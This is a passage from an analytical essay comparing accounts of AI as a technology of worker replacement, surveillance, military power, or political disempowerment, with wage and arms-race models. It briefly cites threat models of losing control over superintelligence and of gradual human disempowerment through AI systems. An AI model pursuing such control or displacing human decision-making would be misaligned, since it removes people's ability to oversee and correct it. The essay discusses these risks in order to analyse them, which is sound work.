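Acemoglu wants these measures because he expects companies to build too little pro-worker AI without them. He blames the business models of the largest technology firms, their fixation on AGI and their low opinion of human skills. He therefore treats the idea that AI will mostly assist workers more as a goal than as a forecast of what the market will do.

### If AI can do the remaining tasks

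The reinstatement effect helps workers only if people do the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines, and AGI as Barnett defines it could do those tasks too. O-ring automation raises pay only while at least one task in the job still needs a person. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that, even when tasks complement each other, the economy approaches full automation if machines' productivity grows without limit as they get more data. The argument from slow adoption holds up better, since even capable machines take time to install, but slow adoption can only delay replacement.

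In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan responded to the growth in capabilities with his team's tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds on the same 70 per cent of tasks is useful because an employer can give it only those, whereas one with a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task usually needs somebody to watch it.

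He also argues that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. Engineers still decide what to build and take responsibility for the result, and this part of the job may be growing. But these are tasks too, and his argument does not show that AI will stay bad at them. His evidence from other occupations is also less settled than it sounds. The lecture says that employment of translators has stayed roughly stable, but the 2025 essay listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

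Narayanan accepts that his framework could fail if AI began to improve itself in an unprecedented way. He does not think any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, because clinical trials, regulation and reorganisation would still take years. In the longer run, he expects people using AI to outperform AI alone at most tasks. Barnett's definition of AGI rules this out, so the two sides disagree about what is possible as well as about timing. Narayanan's answer is partly political, since he wants governments to prevent a future in which AI systems own companies and hire people, which he regards as catastrophic even if the systems behave well.

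None of this implies that AI is mainly for surveillance or war. Someone can expect AI to help nurses, surveyors and programmers keep their jobs and also expect police and military uses to stay small. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. They list mass surveillance and job losses in particular occupations as serious risks, but they don't call surveillance AI's main use. Slow adoption in offices is also poor evidence about how quickly armies and police forces will adopt AI, because they have different budgets, rules and reasons to buy it.

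## The case that AI is mainly a technology of surveillance

The replacement and assistance accounts are about people as workers, but in the surveillance account people matter mostly as sources of data. Its supporters start with internet advertising, where companies made money from predictions about people roughly two decades before ChatGPT.

### Businesses that sell predictions

In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff traces this business to Google in 2001. Google had at first used its records of what people searched for only to improve search. After the dotcom crash its investors wanted revenue, so it began using the records to predict which advertisements people would click. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

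Zuboff calls this kind of business surveillance capitalism. Her term for data beyond what a company needs to improve its service is "behavioural surplus". The company uses this data to make predictions, which it sells to other businesses. Suppose a woman searches for knee pain and then for flat running routes. Google can use both searches to give her better results. It can also charge a shoe company to advertise to her, which makes the shoe company its customer.

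Predictions improve with more data and more kinds of data, so competition pushes companies to collect both. By 2018 Amazon had deals with house builders to install its voice-controlled speakers in ceilings. One of its patents describes software that listens for words such as "bought" or "love" and responds with offers, though a patent doesn't show that Amazon ever used the software. *Big Other* (Zuboff, 2015) describes markets for modifying behaviour as well as predicting it. A car that recommends a restaurant to its driver may cause the visit it predicts.

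Zuboff says algorithms and sensors can serve many economic systems, so a democracy could outlaw surveillance capitalism and keep the technology. *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (Zuboff, 2026) calls for such a ban and compares it to the abolition of child labour and slavery. Her argument is about the companies that control AI, and it would no longer apply if they made their money in another way.

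### A claim about the technology itself

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, goes further. She told a conference that "AI is a surveillance technology", largely inseparable from the industry that collects data to target people (Coldewey, 2023, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker*).

Three claims support this view: that companies build AI from data collected on a mass scale, that AI is most dependable at classifying people and predicting what they will do, and that its most willing buyers want control over others. One claim can be true even if another is false, and chatbots and coding agents affect each claim differently.

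### Where the training data comes from

In 2024 Whittaker said that current AI depends on mass surveillance because it needs the huge amounts of data that internet companies gathered for their own business (The Star, *AI relies on mass surveillance, warns Signal boss*, 2024). In *Open Source*, Whittaker (2026) says that what is really new about today's AI is concentrated data and the computing power to process it. If she is right, the surveillance account is well supported when judged by influence over AI's development, because advertising paid for much of what AI companies now use.

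Her description fits advertising systems closely. It also fits face recognition, which Beraja found had improved in China with police video. It fits language models less well, because they learn largely from books, websites and computer code. Companies collected enormous amounts of this text, often without asking the writers, who may have good reason to complain. But copying text is not the same as surveillance, because an encyclopaedia article about volcanoes reveals very little about its author. Coding agents also learn by writing programs that a computer then tests, which requires no data about anyone's behaviour.

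This may change as companies train agents for other office work. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Meta records what its staff do on their computers to train agents that can do white-collar work on their own. Its American staff cannot opt out, and some worry that the system will capture passwords and health information. Since much of what employees know is unwritten, other companies may also decide they have to watch people work. In that case, the claim about training data would be truer of agents than it was of the first chatbots.

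Even so, the origin of a technology does not determine its use. Whittaker's own app includes a small AI model that finds faces in a photograph so the user can blur them before posting it. The photograph stays on the phone, and companies that build face-recognition databases from social media get nothing useful from the blurred faces.

### What AI does most dependably

Minimize Regret's *Helmut Schmidt Future Prize Winner's Speech* (2024) quotes a 2024 speech in which Whittaker explained advertising as a judgement about what "people like us" want. If people whose data resembles yours bought a scooter, you see advertisements for scooters. She adds that you may see them even if you have just bought one.

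Her example shows that a prediction can be profitable even when it is usually wrong. Suppose one person in 1,000 buys a scooter after seeing an advertisement, and targeting raises this to two. Sales per advertisement double, though 998 people in 1,000 still don't buy. A police force that was wrong about 998 suspects in 1,000 would do serious harm. So although the success of advertising is good evidence that predicting people's behavior is profitable, it is weak support for the claim that AI does so reliably.

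The claim was easier to defend before language models became so capable. *AI Won't Replace You — But It Will Spy on You* (Institute for Policy Studies, 2024) describes AI as machines that make predictions from patterns in large datasets, and calls this a fairly rote function. It concludes that AI is more likely to increase surveillance of workers than to cause mass unemployment. As evidence that AI would not replace people, it notes that driverless cars had not replaced drivers, McDonald's had dropped an automated ordering system, and Google's AI summaries contained absurd mistakes.

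That evidence is now badly out of date. AI writes software and proves theorems, and neither task involves classifying people. Their answers are also easier to check, which helps AI improve at them. A program either passes its tests or fails, whereas an employer who uses AI to predict that a new recruit will leave within two years has to wait two years to find out. So classifying people is probably no longer what AI does most dependably.

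However, language models greatly reduce the work of surveillance. A manager who could never have read a million staff emails can ask a model to list everyone who mentions a trade union. The article's prediction about surveillance could therefore come true even though its low assessment of AI was wrong, and AI could later replace many of the workers it was used to monitor.

### Who wants to buy it

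In a 2023 talk, Whittaker named governments, employers and border control as the main beneficiaries of AI, according to a summary by iGuRu (2023). Her example was a face-recognition camera that assigns a mood or even a character to a passer-by. Such a system can harm people whether or not it is accurate. If a border guard detains a traveller because the software labels her hostile, she misses her flight even if she was only tired.

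A programmer who subscribes to a coding agent wants a working program, and an employer who buys one for a whole department may want to spend less on wages. Replacing a programmer may be worse for her than watching her, but it isn't surveillance. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a poem isn't trying to control anybody either.

Supporters of the surveillance account reply that these customers are also sources of data. Whittaker argued that AI models cost so much to build and run that companies would inevitably sell personal information to pay for them (Axios, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker*, 2024). Dans suggests in *Surveillance Capitalism Gets Personal* (2026) that large technology companies may be building personal assistants to rebuild finely targeted advertising.

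Agents strengthen this reply because they need so much access. To arrange a dinner, an agent may have to read your calendar and messages and use your bank card. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message in transit, but it doesn't stop an agent on the receiving phone from reading it. Whittaker calls agents such as Microsoft's Copilot a backdoor to private data (Constantin, 2026, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*). She has also warned that neither consumers nor businesses are prepared for the risks (Nolan, 2025, *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat*).

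An agent's access to information becomes surveillance only if a company keeps what the agent reads and uses it to predict or influence people. Whether companies do this depends on law and on how they charge for the product. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, runs a chatbot called Confer whose conversations only the user can read. Confer shows that a company can offer a language model without collecting its users' conversations, so surveillance is not inevitable, but most people may not choose such a product and the largest companies may not copy it.

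### Why an employer might pay for monitoring that adds no output

The claim about control is easiest to explain when the buyer is an employer. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that workers can't opt out of monitoring without losing their jobs. It describes call-centre software that analyses a worker's voice during a call and flashes a warning if she talks too fast or pauses for too long. A contributor to Boston Review's *Between Dystopia and Utopia* objects that debates about automation give too little attention to low-wage workers who already live with such systems.

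An employer might buy AI monitoring tools to get more work done. It could also profit from them even if output stayed the same, because monitoring can reduce the wage needed to keep people working honestly.

Suppose a night guard can either patrol a warehouse or sleep in the office. Patrolling costs him effort that he values at *e* dollars a day. If he sleeps, his employer catches him with probability *p* and dismisses him, and he then earns *w*₀ elsewhere instead of his present wage *w*. Sleeping saves him *e* but costs him, on average, *p* times the pay he stands to lose. He patrols if

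*e* ≤ *p* × (*w* − *w*₀)

so the lowest wage at which he does the job honestly is

*w* = *w*₀ + *e*/*p*

If a guard could earn $100 a day elsewhere and values the effort of patrolling at $20, an employer with a 20 per cent chance of catching him skipping patrols has to pay $100 + $20/0.2, or $200 a day. Cameras with software that recognises an empty corridor raise the chance to 80 per cent, and the required wage falls to $100 + $20/0.8, or $125. The guard patrols as before, but the employer saves $75 a day, which was most of the guard's wage premium.

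The saving is largest where supervision was weak. Raising the chance of detection from 20 to 40 per cent cuts the wage by $50, but raising it from 80 to 100 per cent cuts it by only $5. An employer therefore has more to gain from watching lorry drivers or people who work at home than from adding a camera above a desk that a manager can already see.

Acemoglu uses this kind of reasoning in *Harms of AI* to explain how AI could push wages down inefficiently. If the cameras cost $30 a day per guard and let the employer cut each guard's pay by $75, the employer gains $45. It therefore buys the cameras, even though it and the guard together lose $30 and the warehouse is no safer.

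Amazon monitors workers closely and also pays relatively well, which is consistent with the formula. Nextgov's *Economist Calls for Deeper Examination of AI's Risks* (2021) reports that Acemoglu mentioned the company's higher pay but insisted that monitoring does not help workers. Suppose the employer uses its 80 per cent chance of detection to demand a much faster pace, which costs the worker $80 in effort instead of $20. The required wage is $100 + $80/0.8, which is $200 again. His pay hasn't changed, but after subtracting the effort he is left with $120 a day instead of $180, even though monitoring has probably increased output.

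False alarms reduce the employer's gain. If the software also flags honest guards with probability *q*, working honestly protects them less from dismissal, and the required wage becomes *w*₀ + *e*/(*p* − *q*). With *p* at 80 per cent and *q* at 60 per cent, the wage is back at $200. Software that catches most sleeping guards does not help the employer cut pay if it flags honest ones nearly as often. A real employer might take a while to notice this, and some innocent guards would lose their jobs in the meantime.

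### When monitoring helps workers

Monitoring can also do some good that the formula leaves out. A camera that wakes a lorry driver who is falling asleep may save her life and other people's. A sensor that detects a gas leak near a welder protects him with little loss of privacy. Workers might reasonably welcome such systems and still object if managers used the recordings to time their breaks. An employer that only wanted safety could agree not to use them that way.

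Cheaper supervision can also create jobs. Suppose a second warehouse would gain $150 a day from having a guard. Without monitoring it would have to pay him $200, so it hires nobody. With monitoring it can pay $125, which leaves it a gain of $15 after spending $10 a day on cameras. The guard also gains, because after subtracting $20 for his effort he is $5 better off than in his next best job. Whether monitoring is good for workers overall depends partly on how many jobs are like the one at the first warehouse and how many are like the one at the second.

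In the model, an employer can also gain only a limited amount by watching people. Even if the first warehouse caught every sleeping guard, it would still have to pay $120 a day, since nobody would patrol for less. It can therefore save at most $80 on a $200 wage, before paying for the cameras. A machine that patrolled just as well for $50 a day would save it $150, so an employer that could buy either the cameras or the machine would choose the machine.

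## The case that AI is mainly a military technology

The investor Peter Thiel expected AI's keenest buyers to be generals, rather than the governments, employers and advertisers that supporters of the surveillance account expect. In his New York Times article *Good for Google, Bad for America* (2019), he called AI "a military technology" and compared it to nuclear fission. He dismissed talk of superhuman machines and pointed to ordinary abilities, such as computer vision and data analysis, that could help an army learn what its enemy is doing or break into the enemy's computers.

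Thiel admitted that AI also has civilian uses. He criticised Google for opening an AI laboratory in Beijing while leaving Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse reconnaissance images.

Thiel co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells software to armed forces. Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska work there, so all three have a commercial interest in the argument. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Zamiska argue that AI will decide the wars of this century, and that America's rivals will build AI weapons whether or not America does. But they complain that most of the technology industry's money and talent goes to consumer products. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, which was 0.2 per cent of its proposed budget. If they are right, most spending on AI was not military, so their case has to rest on how serious its military effects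 are or on what armies will demand later.

### Why armies might keep buying

An employer who automates its bookkeeping saves the same wages whether or not a foreign company does so too. Military advantage is relative. Catalini and colleagues express this as

*security* = *own capability* − *ψ* × *rival's capability*

where *ψ* is how much the rival's strength matters. If *ψ* is 1, a state with 50 units of capability facing a rival with 40 has a security of 10. If the rival moves up to 60, the state's security falls to −10, although its own forces are as good as before. It therefore has a reason to buy whatever its rival may have.

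Military demand may respond little to price, because a weapon doesn't have to earn a profit. In the early 1960s IBM, the largest private buyer of electronic components, decided that integrated circuits were too new for its next computers. As Slomovic recounts in *Anteing Up* (1988), NASA and the US Air Force accepted the risk and ordered them for the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II missile. Governments still have budgets, though, and Jervis (1978) notes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that rivalry weakens when pressing needs at home make arms more costly to a government.

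A government can also commandeer what private firms build. In the First World War, American officials restricted civilian use of electricity in the main industrial centres so that war factories would have enough. Thiel says Chinese policy requires all research done in China to be shared with the army. But in peacetime Google was able to leave Project Maven after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter, so this part of the argument is much stronger in wartime and in authoritarian states.

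### A game between two rivals

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, includes one about a defence minister whose laboratories already fly drones that can find and kill people without human confirmation. The minister can either agree with a rival state to limit such weapons or build more of them.

Suppose a state with a lead in drones gains 10 and the other state loses 20, because a state that falls behind may lose territory. If neither leads, both get 0. Building the drones costs 4. The table lists the minister's result first and the rival's second.

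| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Minister holds back** | 0, 0 | −20, 6 |
| **Minister builds** | 6, −20 | −4, −4 |

If the rival holds back, the minister gets 6 by building and 0 by holding back. If the rival builds, the minister gets −4 by building and −20 by holding back. Building is better in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build and get −4, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back.

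The result holds only if building costs less than a lead is worth. Suppose the drones might malfunction or start a war that neither side wants, and this danger raises the cost to 12. Building alone now gives −2, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint. But if the rival builds, the minister still does better by building too, with −12 instead of −20. This is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to do whatever the other does. With these numbers, the minister should hold back if the rival is at least 80 per cent likely to do the same. At a cost of 18, a 20 per cent likelihood would be enough, and at any cost above 20 neither state would build.

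*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be a trust dilemma because it could lead to war or to a loss of control over the AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that a pause can serve each state's interest if the harm it fears from losing control is great enough. A faulty drone is much less dangerous to the state that builds it than superintelligence would be, so the prisoner's dilemma is a more plausible model of ordinary AI weapons.

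The game also assumes the states choose once and cannot check on each other. Jervis points out that cooperation can become worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma if the states expect to face the same choice indefinitely. But checking is difficult with AI. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, military and civilian systems are nearly indistinguishable, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart could reveal military secrets.

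Much also depends on how badly a state would suffer if it held back and its rival didn't. Jervis thinks fear of this drives rivalry more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what other powers did because it was an island, while Austria could not because it had strong neighbours.

Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would. Karp and Zamiska's claim that America's adversaries will go ahead regardless also rules out that possibility. It leaves only the right-hand column of the table, where building is the better choice at any cost below 20. They may be right about America's adversaries, but their claim is a judgement about what other governments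 intend, which can't be derived from the game.

Even if every state faces a prisoner's dilemma, it follows only that armies will buy AI, not that they will buy more of it than everyone else or that their spending will rise unusually fast. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's view that the present rivalry is not a true arms race, because military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than arms spending does in such a race.

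### From first user to main user

Thiel predicted that generals would be the first users of AI, which would support his larger claim if first users tended to remain the main users. Integrated circuits, which combine many transistors on one chip, are a good test of this because the American government bought all of them at first. The 1960s sales figures below are from the website History of Computer Communications, and the 1978 figures are from Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*.

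| Year | Total American sales | Federal purchases | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |
| 1978 | $2,080 million | about $208 million | 10% |

Federal purchases of chips grew about fiftyfold in 16 years, but the whole market grew about 500-fold. Military demand contributed to the market's growth by raising output, because each time total output doubled, the cost of making a chip fell by 20 to 30 per cent. At 25 per cent, ten doublings cut the cost to about an eighteenth, which made chips cheap enough to put in office computers and calculators. An early buyer that pays high prices can therefore create a civilian market that later becomes much larger than its own purchases.

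These figures overstate the role of the armed forces because they include NASA. FedTech (2018) reports that NASA alone was buying 60 per cent of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s. Estimates of the total federal share in 1965 also differ, with 72 per cent in one series and 55 per cent in another. The later decline is less in doubt, and Mowery writes that the military accounted for less than 10 per cent of sales by the 1990s.

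The internet followed a similar path, except that soldiers were not its main early users. The Pentagon's research agency paid for its forerunner, ARPANET, which began connecting universities and research laboratories in 1969. Civilian researchers did much to develop the network, and shops, newspapers and households later took it up.

The satellite navigation system GPS has stayed closer to its military origins. The American armed forces built it for their own use, launched the first satellite in 1978, and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. Most receivers are now in phones and cars, and the vast majority of users are civilians, but the armed forces still run the satellites and so keep a great deal of control over the system.

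Civilians adopted the AI that most people now use before the armed forces did. OpenAI prohibited military use when it released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and changed that policy only in early 2024. Chatbots gained millions of civilian users without the government orders that integrated circuits needed before they were cheap enough for businesses.

### Military power through the whole economy

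Even if most uses of AI are civilian, it could transform war. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that a general-purpose technology changes military power mainly through many small improvements and the productivity of the whole economy. They studied electricity, which people around 1900 expected to produce death rays. Its actual military uses included searchlights, radio, and systems that let a battleship fire all its guns together. Electricity also made mass production possible. Britain had 154 military aircraft at the start of the First World War, and by the end its factories were building 30,000 a year.

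Armies could not get these benefits just by buying equipment. Before the war, the Russian army sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and relied on foreign suppliers for important parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian orders sent by radio. The Germans won the battle and captured 100,000 men.

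Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the difference. So Ding and Dafoe also compare the two countries' submarines, which depended much less on a broad industrial base. The gap in submarines was much smaller, and some Russian ones matched the best foreign ones. This supports their explanation, though the comparison covers only one technology and one pair of countries.

If AI resembles electricity, a government that cared only about winning wars would still want hospitals, factories and banks to use AI, because this civilian use would train the engineers and create the wealth its army needs. AI could then be decisive in war while nearly all its use remained civilian. Ding and Dafoe also expected the largest military effects to take decades, perhaps until the 2050s. The effects may come sooner, since AI, unlike electricity, can speed up its own adoption.

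### How a small buyer can steer a technology

A defender of Thiel could reply that armies don't need to be the largest customers to shape what companies build. Early transistors used germanium, which worked only within a narrow range of temperatures. The American military wanted a wider range, so it became a major source of demand for silicon. Silicon overtook germanium in 1966, when the federal government bought only 27 per cent of all semiconductors, and became the standard material for civilian chips too.

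Small orders can also affect whether a company develops a product. In the 1950s IBM expected to sell 250 of its Model 650 computers, 50 of them to the federal government, and those 50 influenced its decision to put the machine into full-scale development. It eventually sold 1,800. Research funding can have a similar effect. Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild's semiconductor division, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of initial government funding had led to about $100 million of research spending, though as a supplier he had reason to speak well of the funding.

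This influence faded as the civilian market grew. By the 1970s, military chips often performed worse than commercial ones, partly because the Pentagon was slow to buy equipment. In 1980 it began a programme to develop very fast chips for its own use, budgeted at just over $200 million. The programme cost nearly $900 million and, according to Mowery, failed to meet its objectives. By then, commercial customers were too important for chip makers to follow the Pentagon's lead.

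Armies buying AI today are probably closer to the Pentagon's position in 1980 than in 1962. They can steer the development of drones and targeting software because they are the main customers, but general-purpose models already have a huge civilian market. Armies might still influence those models by offering companies data they cannot get elsewhere, such as battlefield footage, as Chinese police did with video for face recognition. A government could also compel AI companies to redirect their work without first becoming their largest customer.

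## The case that replacing workers and controlling people go together

Several writers think replacing workers and controlling people go together, rather than being rival purposes for AI as in the accounts so far. Some think both advance because the same companies and governments decide what to build. Others think people become easier to control once nobody needs their work.

### Who decides what to build

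Machines began to take over cotton spinning in Britain in the 1770s, and yarn became much cheaper. Weavers still worked by hand, and with cheap yarn their trade grew to employ several hundred thousand men at good wages. When factory owners later installed steam-powered looms, hand weavers' wages fell by more than half. Most hand weavers still did not move to the factories, which needed few workers and imposed long hours and strict discipline.

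In *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that a small group of factory owners chose to automate and to squeeze the workers they kept, and that an even smaller group of technology leaders seems to be making the same choice now. They expect many people to lose their jobs and the rest to face more surveillance. They also link automation directly to surveillance, because a company that wants to automate as much as possible needs huge amounts of data about how people work and live.

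Their example also shows that workers' fortunes depended on more than the owners' choices. The owners of spinning mills were presumably no kinder than the owners of weaving mills, yet spinning machines made weavers richer because weaving still needed people. O-ring automation would predict this. Better jobs came back partly through technology, when the railways expanded in the 1830s, and partly through politics, as reformers won democratic rights and legal trade unions.

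In *The AI road not taken*, Acemoglu gives a reason to expect too much automation and surveillance even if nobody at an AI company wishes workers harm. Suppose a developer could build a tool that lets nurses offer new treatments, which would earn hospitals $10 million and raise nurses' total pay by $30 million. It could instead build a tool that replaces some nurses and earns hospitals $20 million. The tool for new treatments does at least twice as much good, but hospitals are the customers, so the developer can charge more for the replacement tool. Similarly, a government that buys face-recognition software pays the developer but does not compensate people who become afraid to protest.

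This shows that markets can choose badly, but not that they have done so with AI. Acemoglu points out that American growth not explained by extra labour and capital averaged nearly 2 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, but only a little over 0.5 per cent in the three decades before he wrote in 2021. Poor choices of technology might explain some of the slowdown, but so might other things, and the figures predate generative AI. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu claims more generally that companies and governments are using AI to gain power over workers and citizens. He admits there is no conclusive evidence that the resulting harms are imminent or substantial.

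In a statement on a US Senate website, Acemoglu cites research showing that workplaces with many tasks AI could automate were among the first to adopt it in the late 2010s, and that they cut back on hiring at the same time. He adds that firms often use AI to monitor workers intensively, which harms them and does little for productivity. If he is right, automation and monitoring advanced together, though neither necessarily caused the other.

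Acemoglu thinks governments, democratic oversight and changing norms among researchers could redirect AI. A contributor to Boston Review replies that many AI researchers have already pointed out the problems he describes, but that other people set the commercial goals. This reply supports the view that AI's uses depend on who directs it, but it also suggests that the direction is harder to change.

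### When the threat of replacement is enough

Karl Marx argued that replacing some workers helps employers control the others. People who lose their jobs to machines form what he called the industrial reserve army, and they compete for the jobs that remain, which holds down pay. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (Liu, 2025) explains that Marx therefore saw machinery as a way to undermine strikes as well as cut costs.

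There is good evidence that unemployment weakens the position of people who still have jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites work by the economists David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald, who found that in more than a dozen countries, wages tend to be lower where unemployment is higher.

An employer may not have to buy the machine to pay workers less, because Restrepo's cap on pay applies as soon as the machine is available. An insurance clerk who earns $200 a day may have to accept $165 if software could do her whole job for $170. Employment statistics would show no effect of AI, although the threat of replacement had cut her pay by $35 a day.

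Marx nevertheless thought mass unemployment was unlikely under capitalism. One reason was that displaced workers will accept such low pay that employers have little incentive to buy expensive machines. He also believed that profit comes from paying workers less than the value they produce. In Liu's example, a worker produces $10 of value and receives $4, leaving $6 for the owner. On this view, owners can never do without workers. In Restrepo's model, however, owners of computing power earn nearly all the income and hardly need workers. If Restrepo is right, low pay protects jobs only until machines cost less than the lowest wage people can live on.

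Marx also wrote before unions and labour laws limited how far employers could use such threats. Liu thinks weaker unions and AI are now making work less secure again.

### If rulers no longer need people

Marx's employer still needs some workers. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen to politics if neither employers nor governments needed any. Their arguments differ in detail but share four premises:

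1. Governments look after their citizens largely because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers.
2. AI will fill those roles.
3. Governments will then have much less reason to educate people, respect their rights or keep them out of poverty.
4. Votes, courts and property won't be enough to protect people who are no longer needed.

If all four are true, people lose their power along with their jobs. Drago and Laine expect a small number of humans to hold that power, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think even those humans might gradually hand their decisions to AI systems. Companies and states that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't, so this could happen without any AI seizing control.

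Some historical evidence supports the idea that rulers treat people better when they need them. In an example from Drago and Laine, bronze was so scarce in the ancient world that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and this elite dominated everyone else. Iron later allowed rulers to arm whole armies of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell.

But farming societies depended on human work for almost everything, and Drago and Laine acknowledge that nearly all of them were rigidly hierarchical. A lord who needed peasants could often force them to work. People seem to gain power when rulers need something that is hard to take by force, such as invention, skilled work or the voluntary payment of taxes. Drago and Laine also attribute modern freedoms partly to Enlightenment ideas and greater wealth, neither of which would necessarily disappear.

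Governments still need their citizens' money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest treating these figures as a warning sign, because they predict that rich countries will come to rely on AI companies as oil states rely on oil. Governments also still need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with enough autonomous weapons would not need their consent.

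### What oil states show

Governments with large oil revenues are the closest existing example of rulers who can manage without taxing their people, and their records vary widely. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource revenues of slightly over $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained extremely poor.

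Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. An autocrat who fears a revolt has a reason to share the money. Norway shared its oil wealth without such a threat because it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly democratic states did not.

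Rulers don't always neglect people whose taxes they don't need. Most rich countries already have democratic institutions, which makes Norway a better guide to their future than Equatorial Guinea. However, Norway still gets about 70 per cent of its state revenue from sources other than oil and needs its people to work, so its example doesn't show whether a democracy could last if its citizens were economically useless.

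AI could also remove the pressures that made some autocrats generous. A government that can identify the organisers of a revolt early and send drones against anyone who joins it has less to fear. Oil also runs out, so oil states have a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia has tried to do this while reforming its treatment of women. A government that lived on AI revenue would have much less reason to prepare for that revenue to end.

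### Votes, courts and ownership

Voters don't have to be economically useful to have influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But their pensions rely on workers who pay taxes and hope to retire too, so this is weaker evidence about a country where almost nobody works. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

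Courts also depend on people to carry out their orders. A judge can order a government to release a prisoner, but somebody has to open the cell. If software controls the door, the order takes effect only if the software carries it out. Designers could make the software carry out court orders more reliably than a frightened official would, but the government that buys it may not want that.

Ownership could protect people more directly, because someone who owns part of an AI company gets an income without working. Norway's national fund, which invests its oil money, holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. A 3 per cent return would be worth at least $9,000 a year per citizen. Few countries have anything similar, though, and if a government no longer feared its citizens, it could take their shares.

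Taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income would help people without savings, but the government could threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the policy would give the state more power over people who had already lost their economic power over it. Acemoglu has a similar worry. He doubts that democracy can work without meaningful jobs for most people, and redistribution depends on democracy.

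These are good reasons to think that votes, courts and ownership could fail, but they don't show that all three probably will. Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only what makes matters worse and leaves out organised opposition. People who expect to lose their jobs and influence may well act before that happens. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to turn policy and public opinion against it. Timing is probably crucial, because people can resist most effectively while employers and governments still need them.

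### Whether monitoring speeds up automation

In April 2026, Meta began recording its employees' computer use to train AI agents. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews, but it was also planning to lay off 10 per cent of its staff worldwide. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes an internal memo that described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them.

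More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the recording. Meta then let staff pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later in June, Meta paused the whole programme after making sensitive data visible across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended. The staff won at least the early concessions by protesting, which supports Jedlička's argument. But Meta still needed them, so the episode doesn't show that people could resist as effectively once they were easy to replace.

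If such recordings make agents better at office work, surveillance speeds up the replacement of workers. *Data-Driven Automation* models this process, in which work produces data as a by-product, machines use the data to improve, and labour "trains its own replacement". Data from one task can also help automate related ones, so recording accountants might help a company automate some of the work of tax advisers.

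Monitoring can also slow automation down. It can reduce the pay an employer needs to offer for honest work, as with the night guard, and cheap workers are less tempting to replace. If *w* is the daily cost of employing someone and *c* is the daily cost of a machine that does the same work equally well, the saving from automation is

*s* = *w* − *c*

Monitoring lowers the cost of labor (*w*) by cutting pay, and recordings may lower the cost of using a machine (*c*) by improving the machine. Automation becomes more attractive only if *c* falls by more than *w*.

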